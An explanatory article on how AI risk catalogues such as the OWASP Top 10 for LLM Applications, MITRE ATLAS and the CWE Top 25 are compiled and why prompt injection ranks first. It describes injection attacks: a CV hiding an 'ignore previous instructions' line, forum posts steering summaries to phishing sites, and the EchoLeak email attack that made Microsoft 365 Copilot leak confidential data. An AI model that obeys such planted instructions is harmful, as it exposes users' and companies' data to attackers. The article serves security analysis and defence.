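# How AI risk catalogues are compiled and how they rank prompt injection

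## What AI risk catalogues are, who publishes them and what prompt injection is

An AI risk catalogue is a published, maintained list of the ways AI systems fail, cause harm or are successfully attacked. The best known is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. It covers software built on large language models (LLMs), which produce text and can control other programs. Prompt injection is input that makes an LLM act in ways its developer did not intend. OWASP (2026) published the third edition on 3 August and ranked prompt injection first, as it had in the previous two editions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if recorded incidents alone had determined the ranking.

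OWASP argues that the low incident count understates the danger of prompt injection. "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database," it wrote in a passage quoted by Infosecurity Magazine. That may well be right, but it is also roughly what one would expect from people whose vote the data had failed to support. A sceptic can read the same low count as a sign that practitioners overrate the danger. Much of the disagreement depends on what prompt injection is and what counts as an incident.

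### How prompt injection works

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. When someone asks an LLM-based assistant a question, the application almost always adds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) in front of it. Many products also search a mailbox, a document store or the web and paste in whatever looks relevant, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system prompt, the user's text and the retrieved content all reach the model as one stream of tokens. The model processes all of it the same way, by repeatedly predicting the next token and adding it to the end.

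Nothing in that procedure enforces a difference between instructions and the text the model is given to read. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system. The developer instructs the model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the application then adds each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter can't see the line, but the model receives it as more tokens, which look just like an instruction.

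Prompt injection resembles an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a website asks for a surname and pastes the answer into an SQL command. An attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead of a surname, and the database will run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the surname separately, and the database engine fills the blank without ever treating the contents as a command. If an attacker types a command to delete a table, the database handles that text as a surname. This works because database engines distinguish between commands and data.

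LLMs have no equivalent. Developers try to supply one by wrapping outside content in tags, training models to give the developer's instructions priority, and running separate classifiers that look for injection attempts. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but the tags are tokens in the same stream, and an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways to get past a filter. He prefers to think of an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. On that view, it is sensible to assume that the model will sometimes follow instructions from the wrong person, and to use ordinary code to limit what it can then do.

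He bases his claim that prompt injection may never be completely fixed on how current models work. He words it cautiously ("very possible") and doesn't rule out a future design with a real boundary. His argument explains why better training can make these attacks succeed less often without making them impossible.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection is direct when the user types it. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a user who tells a translation app to ignore its directions and produce a taunt instead. Prompt injection is indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as a CV or a forum post. For example, a forum post can tell LLMs to send readers to a phishing site, and an LLM that summarises the discussion then includes the site in its summary.

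The distinction matters mainly because it affects who is harmed. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and often can do little more than misuse their own session, although the attack can also expose other people's data if the application has access to it. In indirect injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never have had access to the system. Under a definition given by Infosecurity Magazine, prompt injection doesn't require an attacker, because a legitimate user's input also counts if it changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

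In careful usage, jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for building a weapon. It targets the model's safety training and doesn't require a surrounding application. An injected instruction, by contrast, may ask for something ordinary, such as a summary of a confidential file, but come from someone who has no right to request it.

People often treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. In the first edition of OWASP's list, the prompt injection entry, *LLM01*, gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. IBM treats them as different techniques but notes that many writers use the words interchangeably. A count of prompt injections can change a good deal depending on whether it includes jailbreaks.

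### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending someone an email. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's mail, files and chats. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak.

The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions that seem written for a human recipient. Later, the employee asks Copilot about ordinary business. Copilot's search adds the email to the model's context along with the company's own documents, the model follows the email's instructions, and confidential material goes to the attacker's server. The literature calls this a "zero-click" attack because nobody has to click on anything. Anything in the model's context could have leaked, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched, according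 to *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs' customer Q&A page.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as the first known case of someone using prompt injection to steal data from a production system. Willison (2025), a developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, saw it as an extended version of an attack that had already turned up in "a dozen different products". He says the danger arises whenever one system combines access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send data out. Willison seems right that the attack resembles earlier ones, but it was new in how little the victim had to do.

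Reddy and Gujral also give the timeline. The first remediation work came in April 2025, and in May Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs published on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack, and Aim Labs reported Microsoft's confirmation that it had affected no customers. (Aim Labs was less consistent on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, wrote that to the team's knowledge no administrator setting would have stopped it, while the question-and-answer page mentions a setting that keeps Copilot away from external email.)

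### Risk, threat, weakness, vulnerability, incident

Ordinary speech treats these five words as near-synonyms, and security people mostly don't.

A risk is a possible harm, considered together with how likely it is and how bad it would be. With EchoLeak, the risk was that outsiders would obtain a company's confidential data through the company's assistant. A threat is whoever or whatever might cause that harm, in this case an outsider with an email account who wants the data.

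A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many products. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalogue of weaknesses. Microsoft files EchoLeak under CWE-74, the general type for injection, according to the record at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. An earlier copy of the record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists it under CWE-77, command injection. Neither type is specific to language models. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page shows 10,775 vulnerabilities under CWE-74, and one of the more recent is a flaw in an Edimax network device.

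A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product, and publicly known ones usually receive a CVE number. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. A vulnerability can also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the GCVE record for EchoLeak contains two. Microsoft gave it 9.3 ("critical"), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 ("high"). The scores differ only because Microsoft judged that the attack reached beyond the vulnerable component and allowed a little tampering with data, while the database's analysts judged that it did neither.

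An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly did so, or came under attack. Whether EchoLeak counts depends on how strictly that definition is read. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the same record, and no customer lost anything, so on a strict reading EchoLeak was a vulnerability but not an incident. On a looser reading it was an incident, because researchers had a working attack on a widely used product and only their decision to report it prevented real thefts. Reddy and Gujral use "real-world" in their subtitle, which is accurate in that the product was in real use, although the attack had no victims.

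OWASP's own count leans towards the looser reading. Its incident records came from public vulnerability databases, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, so the count can presumably include a flaw with no known victim as readily as a theft. But EchoLeak was in a service that only Microsoft runs. A company in that position can often fix a flaw without customers noticing, and outside counts then depend on its willingness to publish.

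### Who publishes the catalogues

OWASP (2026) credits its latest list to hundreds of AI security experts. The project has commercial sponsors, some of which sell AI security products. The list is for developers and security teams who want to know what to deal with first, and it has only ten entries.

MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they try to achieve it). ATLAS draws on observed attacks and on demonstrations by red teams, who attack systems to test them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), which sorts attacks into a taxonomy and defines the terms used to describe them. It is based on a large literature review and consultations with specialists, according to the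 OECD.

These catalogues classify attacks differently. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) matched their own eleven types of attack to entries in the NIST taxonomy and ATLAS. Their prompt injection type corresponds to six entries in NIST and four in ATLAS, where jailbreaking has its own entry. They criticise NIST for sorting attacks by the attacker's objective, because this means some attacks are described twice. For example, NIST gives separate identifiers to "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs", which they consider the same attack. They also criticise the OWASP list for including little about what an attacker needs to be able to do. Both criticisms seem fair, though a list of ten has no room for that detail.

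The MIT AI Risk Initiative collects from other people's catalogues. Its repository holds more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks and papers, and most of its subject areas have little to do with hackers: discrimination, misinformation, lost jobs, environmental damage. The AI Incident Database collects events instead, and sorts them with the MIT taxonomy. Of 988 incidents sorted this way, 283 fall under malicious actors and misuse and only 76 under privacy and security, the heading that would take in prompt injection. (A program did the sorting, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.)

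Companies publish frameworks too. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) argue that the catalogues from MITRE, NIST and OWASP each cover only part of the field. They include a table that compares the frameworks on seven dimensions, in which Cisco's own is the only one with a "yes" in every row. Cisco's framework is broad, and includes harmful content, which the security catalogues mostly omit.

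| Catalogue | What it lists | Who maintains it | How often it changes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Ten categories of security risk in LLM software | An open community of practitioners, with vendor sponsors | New editions: 2023, 2025, 2026 | Yes, 1 to 10 |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' tactics and techniques, with case studies | MITRE, with contributors from industry, universities and government | Continually | No; grades the evidence for techniques |
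| NIST AI 100-2 | Attacks, mitigations and terms | NIST, with university and industry authors | January 2024, revised March 2025 | No |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative repository | Over 1,600 risks of every kind | MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland | Regular updates | Not in the repository; experts set priorities separately |
| AI Incident Database | Reported incidents | The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | As reports come in | No, but gives counts by category |
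| Cisco framework (Chang and colleagues) | 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques, 112 subtechniques, 25 categories of harmful content | Cisco's AI security researchers | Updates as threats emerge | No; each organisation sets its own priorities |

### Four ways to say what matters most

There are four main approaches to ranking these risks. The first is to rank them by practitioners' votes. OWASP still relies mostly on this method, though it now gives recorded incidents a minority of the weight. The second is to rank by recorded events alone. The third, which MITRE uses in ATLAS, is to grade the quality of the evidence for each technique and let readers make their own ranking. The fourth is to estimate each harm's probability and severity and rank by the two together.

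EchoLeak counts differently under each method. Practitioners may well have it in mind when they vote. In a tally of recorded events, it is one entry among thousands, or is left out if the tally requires a victim. Someone grading evidence would classify it as an attack that researchers have demonstrated but that nobody has caught a criminal using. For probability, the GCVE record includes an estimate from EPSS, a statistical model that predicts whether attackers will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, the estimate was about 7%, higher than for about 94% of scored vulnerabilities, even though Microsoft had fixed the flaw eighteen months earlier.

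## The case for ranking by practitioner vote: the OWASP lists

OWASP has ranked LLM risks by vote since its first edition, when it had little other evidence to use. In early 2024 Steve Wilson, who founded the project, was planning the second edition and wanted it to draw on vulnerability records, as OWASP's other lists do. He told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that some CVE descriptions were "not conducive to recording the risks that we're seeing with large language models". He contrasted these risks with SQL injection. A program is either vulnerable to SQL injection or it isn't, which is easy to record for a single product. An LLM takes in untrusted text whenever anyone uses it, so the useful questions are how vulnerable it is and to what.

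Wilson's team therefore asked people in application security what they were seeing that the data might be missing. The argument for this is mostly about timing. Before anyone can count an attack, someone has to invent it, use or demonstrate it, report it and write a record. People who attack and defend these systems every day see attacks at the start of that process. Developers have to decide now what their software may read and do, and a list based only on records would reach them late.

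There is some evidence that ranking by practitioner vote works. Voters put prompt injection first in August 2023, about seventeen months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak to Microsoft. They also listed supply chain risks, such as a poisoned model that a developer downloads and builds on. Wilson recalled in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI* that these risks were mostly theoretical at the time, but by late 2024 he was calling the AI supply chain "a dumpster fire of epic proportions". Voters also ranked excessive agency eighth when most LLM applications were still simple chat windows.

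That is a decent record, though hits are easier to notice than misses. The 2023 list also included insecure plugin design and model theft, and neither had its own entry in the next list. Wilson also concedes that the community misjudged how avoidable prompt injection was. In 2023 it looked comparable to SQL injection, which developers can largely avoid by taking care. He now considers it about as unavoidable as death and taxes, according to ReversingLabs.

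Another argument for expert judgment is that people who know how LLM applications work can rank risks by exposure, without foresight or any recorded incidents. John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core group behind the first edition, explained its order in Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*. Prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it, while insecure plugin design came seventh because it affects only applications with plugins. Ranking by exposure gives every developer a good reason to read the prompt injection entry first, but it doesn't show how much damage an injection usually does.

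### How a proposal becomes an entry

Wilson wrote version 0.1 alone over a weekend in spring 2023. He later admitted that his early list was "primarily machine generated" in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. A group then took over that OWASP counts at nearly 500 experts, with more than 125 active contributors. They brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Sub-teams revised each entry and released it for public review.

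The second edition, dated 2025 but published in November 2024, is better documented. Anyone could observe or contribute, according to ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. The timetable that OWASP (2024) published in April began with a vote on the existing entries and a month for new proposals, followed by a vote on the proposals, a period for merging them and a further vote to rank what was left. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) required anyone proposing a risk to copy a template, fill it in completely and upload it to a shared folder.

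By mid-June 2024 there were 34 candidates. OWASP's newsletter that month described them all and linked to the ballot, which readers could fill in until the end of June. Many overlapped. Two were about leaks of the system prompt and two about using up a system's resources. Besides a proposed rewrite of the prompt injection entry, there were separate candidates for instructions hidden in images, audio or video and for "indirect context injection". If all of these had become entries, several kinds of prompt injection would have competed with one another in the ranking.

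The project's core team merged entries, which brought the list down to 13 in September and 12 in October. Each entry had a named lead, who wrote the text and incorporated other people's comments. Rachel James was the lead for prompt injection, for example, and Ads Dawson, who led the whole edition, was responsible for three existing entries and one of the new candidates.

In the last ballot, which closed on 15 October, voters could each choose ten of the twelve. OWASP's October 2024 newsletter doesn't explain how those choices became an order, and this matters more than it may seem. If voters simply ticked ten names, each ballot did little more than pick two risks to leave out, and first place went to whichever risk the fewest people omitted. That would show broad agreement that prompt injection belongs on the list, which is a weaker finding than agreement that it is the worst thing on it.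 (Backdoor attacks and insecure design, both candidates in September, got no entry in the final ten.)

The team settled the final version at a meeting on 23 October, according to the episode notes for OWASP's *Meeting October 23 2024 Finalizing The 2025 Top 10 And More!* (2024). So the public voted, but a much smaller group set the choices and decided how much each one covered. OWASP had named sixteen people to the core team in April, and some entry leads came from outside that team.

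For the 2026 edition, OWASP put out an open call for survey responses in its February 2026 newsletter. It gave the vote three-quarters of the weight and incident records one-quarter. OWASP had hoped to use data earlier and invited companies and researchers to contribute some in the summer of 2024, but Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time there was enough to influence the decisions.

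The newsletters that called the votes and the press releases that announced the results don't state how many people voted in 2024 or 2026, who employed them or what formula turned their choices into ranks. The project had more than 30,000 members in September 2026, by its own count on LinkedIn, but neither that figure nor the "hundreds" of experts behind the 2026 edition is a count of voters. The early 2024 survey drew a little over 100 responses. OWASP's July 2024 newsletter does link to the results of that summer's voting, and Zimbres (2024) posted the survey data and a dashboard in *OWASP-Survey*.

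### Three editions compared

The table gives each category's rank in all three editions. For entries whose names changed, it follows a mapping by Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents.

| Category (2026 name, with earlier names) | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
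| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning (2023: training data poisoning) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (2023: overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (2025: system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (2023: insecure output handling) | 2 | 5 | 10 |
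| Insecure plugin design | 7 | – | – |
| Model theft | 10 | – | – |

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third because the vote and the incident records both supported a higher rank. The category covers systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. For instance, an add-on that only has to read a mailbox may also be able to send from it. By 2026 companies were routinely giving LLMs tools, memory and access to files, so a model that went wrong could do more than produce a bad answer. Larry Maccherone, who runs the software company Lumenize, disputes the new rank. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs considerable agency to find and fix its own security gaps, and that limiting it makes the system less secure. He may be right about some systems, but the category concerns agency that the task doesn't require, such as a mail reader's ability to send mail.

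Unbounded consumption rose from tenth to sixth, the biggest climb on the list, although Invicti says the biggest was excessive agency, which rose three places. The category began as denial of service, in which an attacker floods a system until it stops working. OWASP widened it in 2025 to include unexpected costs, and the 2026 entry focuses on how little it takes for an attacker to cause expensive computation. Agents make this worse because one request can set off long reasoning, calls to other services and repeated retries. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that a request can turn into "dozens or hundreds of operations behind the scenes". An agent stuck in a loop can run up the same bill without an attacker.

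Improper output handling had the largest fall, from fifth to tenth, after coming second in 2023. It occurs when an application passes on a model's output without checking it, for example by inserting it into a web page where the browser then runs any code it contains. The entry fell even though OWASP widened it in 2026 to cover more problems, including insecure code written by AI assistants. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, said it fell because everything above it had become more urgent, not because output handling had become safe. That could well be true, but the ranking can't confirm it. The list shows only the order of the risks, and a risk can fall either because it shrank or because others grew.

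### Merged entries and shifting numbers

Some of the movement in the table comes from redrawn categories. Model theft is now part of unbounded consumption, on the reasoning that someone who can query a model without limit can copy its behaviour. OWASP split insecure plugin design between excessive agency, which covers what a plugin is allowed to do, and supply chain, which covers where it came from. Overreliance became misinformation, which moved the focus from the user who trusts a wrong answer to the answer itself. One of the 2024 proposals was for a similar change, on the grounds that relying on a model too much doesn't cause it to make things up.

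The handling of system prompt leakage shows how much discretion the editors have. The July 2024 newsletter suggested dividing the topic among three existing entries. OWASP (2024) instead gave it its own entry, citing real exploits and strong demand from the community. In 2026 OWASP renamed the entry "hidden context exposure" and extended it to everything an application gives the model without showing the user, such as tool descriptions.

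The 2026 edition added no new categories. According to Respan, OWASP reasoned that thin new categories would have divided the list without improving it. OWASP therefore put instructions hidden in images or audio under prompt injection, which already covered direct and indirect attacks. This is a sensible editorial choice, and it also helps prompt injection stay first, because voters worried about any of these attacks all vote for the same category.

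A more practical problem is that OWASP uses rank as an identifier, so a risk's label changes whenever its rank does. LLM06 meant sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency in 2025, and it now means unbounded consumption. LLM03, LLM04, LLM05, LLM07, LLM08 and LLM10 have also had a different meaning in each of the three editions. Only LLM01 has kept the same meaning, prompt injection, in all three.

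OWASP numbers risks by rank, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. If a tester reported an "LLM06" finding in 2025 because a company's assistant could delete files it only needed to read, a colleague who looks up that number in the current list will think the problem is runaway costs. OWASP's full labels include the year (LLM06:2025), which prevents this confusion as long as people write it down. CWE avoids the problem altogether because its numbers don't express a rank.

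### A separate list for agents

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications at a summit in London in December 2025. OWASP (2026) describes the list as "globally peer-reviewed", but its announcement does not mention a public vote or explain how the team ordered the entries. CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* lists goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents among the entries.

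Prompt injection has no entry of its own in the agentic list. It falls mainly under the first entry, agent goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve. Indirect injection is an obvious way to do that. The entry is named for what happens to the agent, whereas the LLM list names the input that causes it. An injection can also fall under another entry. For example, if the agent saves the attacker's text to its long-term memory, that text can mislead it in every later session that draws on the same memory.

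OWASP explicitly separated its two lists in the 2026 LLM edition. The LLM list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the agentic list applies once the model is an actor that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. The recruiter's system described earlier is a component as long as it only scores CVs. If it also writes to candidates, books interviews and stores information about past applicants, it is an actor, and the line hidden in the CV can affect those messages, bookings and records as well as getting one candidate an undeserved interview.

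The boundary between the two lists is less clear than that example suggests. Excessive agency, third on the LLM list, is largely about models that use tools. OWASP handles the overlap with cross-references and reasonably advises developers to read both lists. But the overlap complicates any claim about where injection ranks, because the same attack can be classed as LLM01 in one report and goal hijacking in another.

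### Who votes and who pays

Practitioners may vote for the problems they are paid to solve. Wilson said that many responses to the early 2024 survey came from people whose companies wanted to be involved, and that a lot of these were new AI security firms. Itamar Golan, the head of one such firm, Prompt Security, was on the core team for the 2025 edition. His company was among the eleven sponsors that OWASP announced in the same press release as the finished list. In the release, OWASP told prospective sponsors that their support would enhance their reputation "as a thought leader in the industry".

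In its March 2026 announcement, OWASP listed former sponsors that bigger companies had bought, including Lakera (bought by Check Point) and Prompt Security (bought by SentinelOne). It cited these acquisitions as a sign of its frameworks' part in "shaping the AI security market". Fujitsu, a new sponsor, said it was using OWASP's material to develop its own vulnerability scanners. A company that sells a scanner for the listed risks has good reason to want the list taken seriously.

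The dates count against the simplest version of this worry. Prompt injection ranked first in August 2023, more than a year before the sponsorship programme existed, and the final ballot for the 2025 edition closed a month before OWASP announced the programme. The sponsors also have different interests, so vendors who wanted prompt injection first would have had to outvote vendors with other products to sell. Securiti, which sells data security, praised the 2025 list for showing that protecting the model and analysing prompts isn't enough. When the 2026 list came out, Michael Bargury of Zenity, which secures AI agents, said in OWASP's announcement that enterprises can use excessive agency to decide where to start.

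A bias that most voters share is harder to rule out. Most people who answer an OWASP survey work in security, and they may rate a risk higher if security teams are responsible for handling it. Misinformation is a possible example, since voters put it near the bottom but it is near the top in the incident records. A model's confident wrong answer looks like a quality problem, which another department usually handles.

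Familiarity may also affect the vote. Krishna Sankar, who edited the project's newsletter, also led the entry on retrieval-augmented generation. In OWASP's September 2024 newsletter he asked readers to vote for it "to make sure it gets the recognition it deserves", which he called a shameless plug. The entry, renamed vector and embedding weaknesses, finished eighth. It might have finished there without the plug, because most companies were by then building their LLM applications on retrieval, and Wilson called the entry "a must-add".

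Old entries also have an advantage over new ones. Eight of the ten categories in the 2025 edition descend from the 2023 list, and all ten in the 2026 edition descend from the 2025 list. This could be because the main risks are stable, or because people tend to vote for names they already know. Such a tendency would favor prompt injection, which has been first in every edition.

OWASP's main answer to all this is openness. Anyone can join, propose a risk, vote or comment on a draft, and the drafts are public. This makes it hard for one company to take control of the list unnoticed. But the argument for voting was that people who attack and defend LLM systems every day see new attacks first, and a ballot that any newsletter reader can fill in doesn't select for those people. Without a breakdown of the voters, outsiders can't tell how many had ever handled an injection attempt.

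The project's other answer is the 2026 check against incident data, which Wilson describes as testing the community's expertise against thousands of real incidents. The records helped to lift misinformation from ninth to seventh. The check is a limited safeguard against biased voting, because the vote keeps most of the weight and the list followed it over the incident data on prompt injection.

### Are ten entries enough?

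Chang and colleagues at Cisco object to the top-ten format because they consider ten entries too few and too coarse to guide detailed work. Some people at OWASP had similar doubts and asked in the June 2024 newsletter whether the list should become a top 20 or even a top 40.

The list stayed at ten entries. The reasoning that prevailed, according to OWASP's November 2024 newsletter, was that "It's a top list, not an everything list". Wilson said in the newsletter that he had never minded some overlap between entries, because he wanted the document to get people thinking about the risks and did not intend it as a tidy taxonomy. He thought the description was the most important thing to get right, so that people understand why they should worry. He seems right about the length, since a developer can read ten entries in an afternoon and few will read all the subtechniques in Cisco's framework.

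The more serious complaint, at least for prompt injection, is that the categories are too broad. The entry now covers a user playing tricks on a translation app, an email that makes an assistant leak company files, instructions hidden in an audio clip, and text that stays in an agent's memory. These differ in who can carry them out, who gets hurt and what would limit the damage. A team that sees prompt injection ranked first still has to work out which of them to test for first.

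## The case for ranking by recorded incidents and advisories

Developers use rankings to decide where to spend limited time, which is a good reason to base them on what has gone wrong in real software. Anyone who doubts such a ranking can get the records and repeat the calculation. A vote for prompt injection can't be checked this way, because it is evidence only of what the voter thinks. Records contain mistakes too, but a critic can point to the entry that is wrong.

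Ranking by records also limits the influence of publicity. People who vote from memory will tend to remember EchoLeak, which has a name, a research paper and its own question-and-answer page. They are less likely to remember a server that someone left without a login check, which gets only an advisory number, though it may let in far more attackers. The choice of method matters for categories like prompt injection, where practitioners' views and the incident evidence disagree. It makes little difference for sensitive information disclosure, second on the 2026 LLM list, where the two matched closely, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

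Security people have ranked ordinary software flaws from records for years, with far more data than anyone has for AI.

### The OWASP web application list

OWASP's oldest top ten covers web applications. Companies that test software, including Veracode, Semgrep and Bugcrowd, donated results for more than 2.8 million applications for its eighth edition, *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). For each CWE weakness, OWASP asked each company how many applications it had tested in a year and how many had the weakness at least once. The incidence rate is the second number divided by the first.

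OWASP ignores how often a flaw recurs within one application, so four instances count the same as 4,000. Automated tools list every instance, while human testers tend to write a flaw up once, so counting instances would partly measure whether a tool or a person did the testing.

OWASP then sorted 248 weaknesses into ten categories. Broken access control, which lets users reach data or functions they shouldn't, came first. On average, 3.73% of tested applications had one or more of its weaknesses. Cryptographic failures came fourth, despite a slightly higher average of 3.80%. Incidence is half of what OWASP calls the risk equation, and the other half is how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and how much damage follows. OWASP estimated that second half from the CVSS scores of past vulnerabilities.

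Even with all this data, OWASP uses it to choose only eight of the ten entries. The other two come from a survey that 221 security experts answered, according to longform.social's *Software supply chain risks join the OWASP top 10 list*. OWASP calls the method "data-informed, but not blindly data-driven". As with the LLM list, the main reason is timing, because a test for a new type of flaw can take years to be added to testing tools. Some flaws may never be testable at scale. OWASP expects logging and alerting failures, ninth on the list, to always be underrepresented in the data.

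Software supply chain failures came third on the web list despite having the fewest occurrences of any category. Survey respondents overwhelmingly named them a top concern, and OWASP attributes the limited data to the difficulty of testing for them. The flaws that did reach the vulnerability databases had the highest average scores for exploitability and impact. OWASP makes a similar argument for prompt injection, ranking it high despite few records and explaining why the records are few. But the web list limits such exceptions to two places, while on the LLM list the vote has three-quarters of the weight for every entry.

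OWASP also knows how many applications the testers looked at for the web list, so it can calculate rates such as 3.73%. The public AI records described below contain only events and flaws, with no count of the systems in which nobody found anything. A rise in recorded prompt injections could therefore mean that LLM applications are getting less secure, or just that there are more of them.

### The CWE Top 25 formula

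MITRE's annual Top 25 ranks individual weaknesses and involves no vote. The 2025 list covers 39,080 CVE records published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) sets out the formula, which multiplies how common a weakness is by how severe its vulnerabilities are:

- Frequency = (records for this weakness − smallest count for any weakness) ÷ (largest count − smallest count)
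- Severity = (average CVSS score for this weakness − lowest CVSS score) ÷ (highest CVSS score − lowest CVSS score)
- Score = frequency × severity × 100

Frequency and severity therefore both run from 0 to 1. As an invented example, suppose the rarest weakness in a dataset has 10 records, the most common has 1,010, and CVSS scores range from 2 to 10.

| Invented weakness | Records | Average CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Score |
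|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,010 | 6.0 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 50.0 |
| B | 510 | 9.0 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 43.8 |
| C | 20 | 9.8 | 0.01 | 0.975 | 1.0 |

Weakness A ranks first although its flaws are much milder than B's. Weakness C scores almost zero despite being the most severe of the three. The rarest weakness, with 10 records, would score zero even if all of them had the maximum CVSS score. MITRE intends this because it believes a list of dangerous mistakes shouldn't highlight mistakes that developers rarely make. That is reasonable for mature software, but it means a new kind of attack can't rank high until enough records accumulate.

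The actual scores drop steeply after first place. Agilicus' *Why we are still patching the same vulnerabilities*, a security vendor's commentary, gives 60.38 for first place, 28.72 for second and 13.64 for third. Record counts vary far more between weaknesses than average severities do, so the ranking depends mostly on frequency. *Measurements of the Most Significant* (2021) criticised an earlier version of the equation and proposed one that takes a double logarithm of the counts, which brings their spread closer to that of the severity scores. The paper also corrected an error in the normalisation. MITRE's 2025 formula still uses plain counts.

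The result also depends on how finely the catalogue divides weaknesses. If MITRE split B into two weaknesses with 255 records each, both would score about 21, far below A. A similar change happened in 2025, when MITRE stopped grouping specific weaknesses into a set of 130 broader ones. Improper privilege management (CWE-269) had 219 records under its own number but would have had 633 with its more specific "children" included. The higher count would probably have kept it on the list, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). The same change brought three kinds of buffer overflow onto the list.

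Anyone can redo the arithmetic, but assigning the labels takes judgment. MITRE flagged 9,468 records whose labels looked too vague or possibly wrong, asked the 281 organisations that had published them to check, and got answers on 2,459. One prolific publisher had often filed a flaw under both a specific weakness and its broader parent, which inflated the parent's count, so MITRE deleted the parent labels. These are editorial decisions much like OWASP's mergers of LLM entries, but MITRE recorded them with the numbers, so a critic can undo any of them and see what changes.

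### Where SQL injection and prompt injection stand

SQL injection is second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before, and the year's records for it rose by almost 1,000. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in a visitor's browser, is first. Developers have long known how to prevent SQL injection, so its rank mostly reflects how often they skip the precautions or make a mistake.

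The ranking changes a lot when it counts only flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA lists these in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) applied the Top 25 formula to the 182 records from the same period that appear in the KEV catalogue.

| Weakness | Rank among all records | Rank among exploited flaws | Exploited flaws listed with the Top 25 |
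|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Outside the top ten | 4 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Code injection | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Command injection (general) | 23 | Outside the top ten | 2 |

The mistakes developers make most often differ somewhat from the ones attackers prefer to exploit, which complicates the idea that a ranking should simply follow what has gone wrong. The exploited-only ranking rests on little data, though it seems closer to actual harm. Below tenth place, a single record can change a rank, according to MITRE, and the eleventh weakness had only four records. MITRE also warns that some kinds of exploit are much harder for defenders to detect than others, so the KEV catalogue may underreport them.

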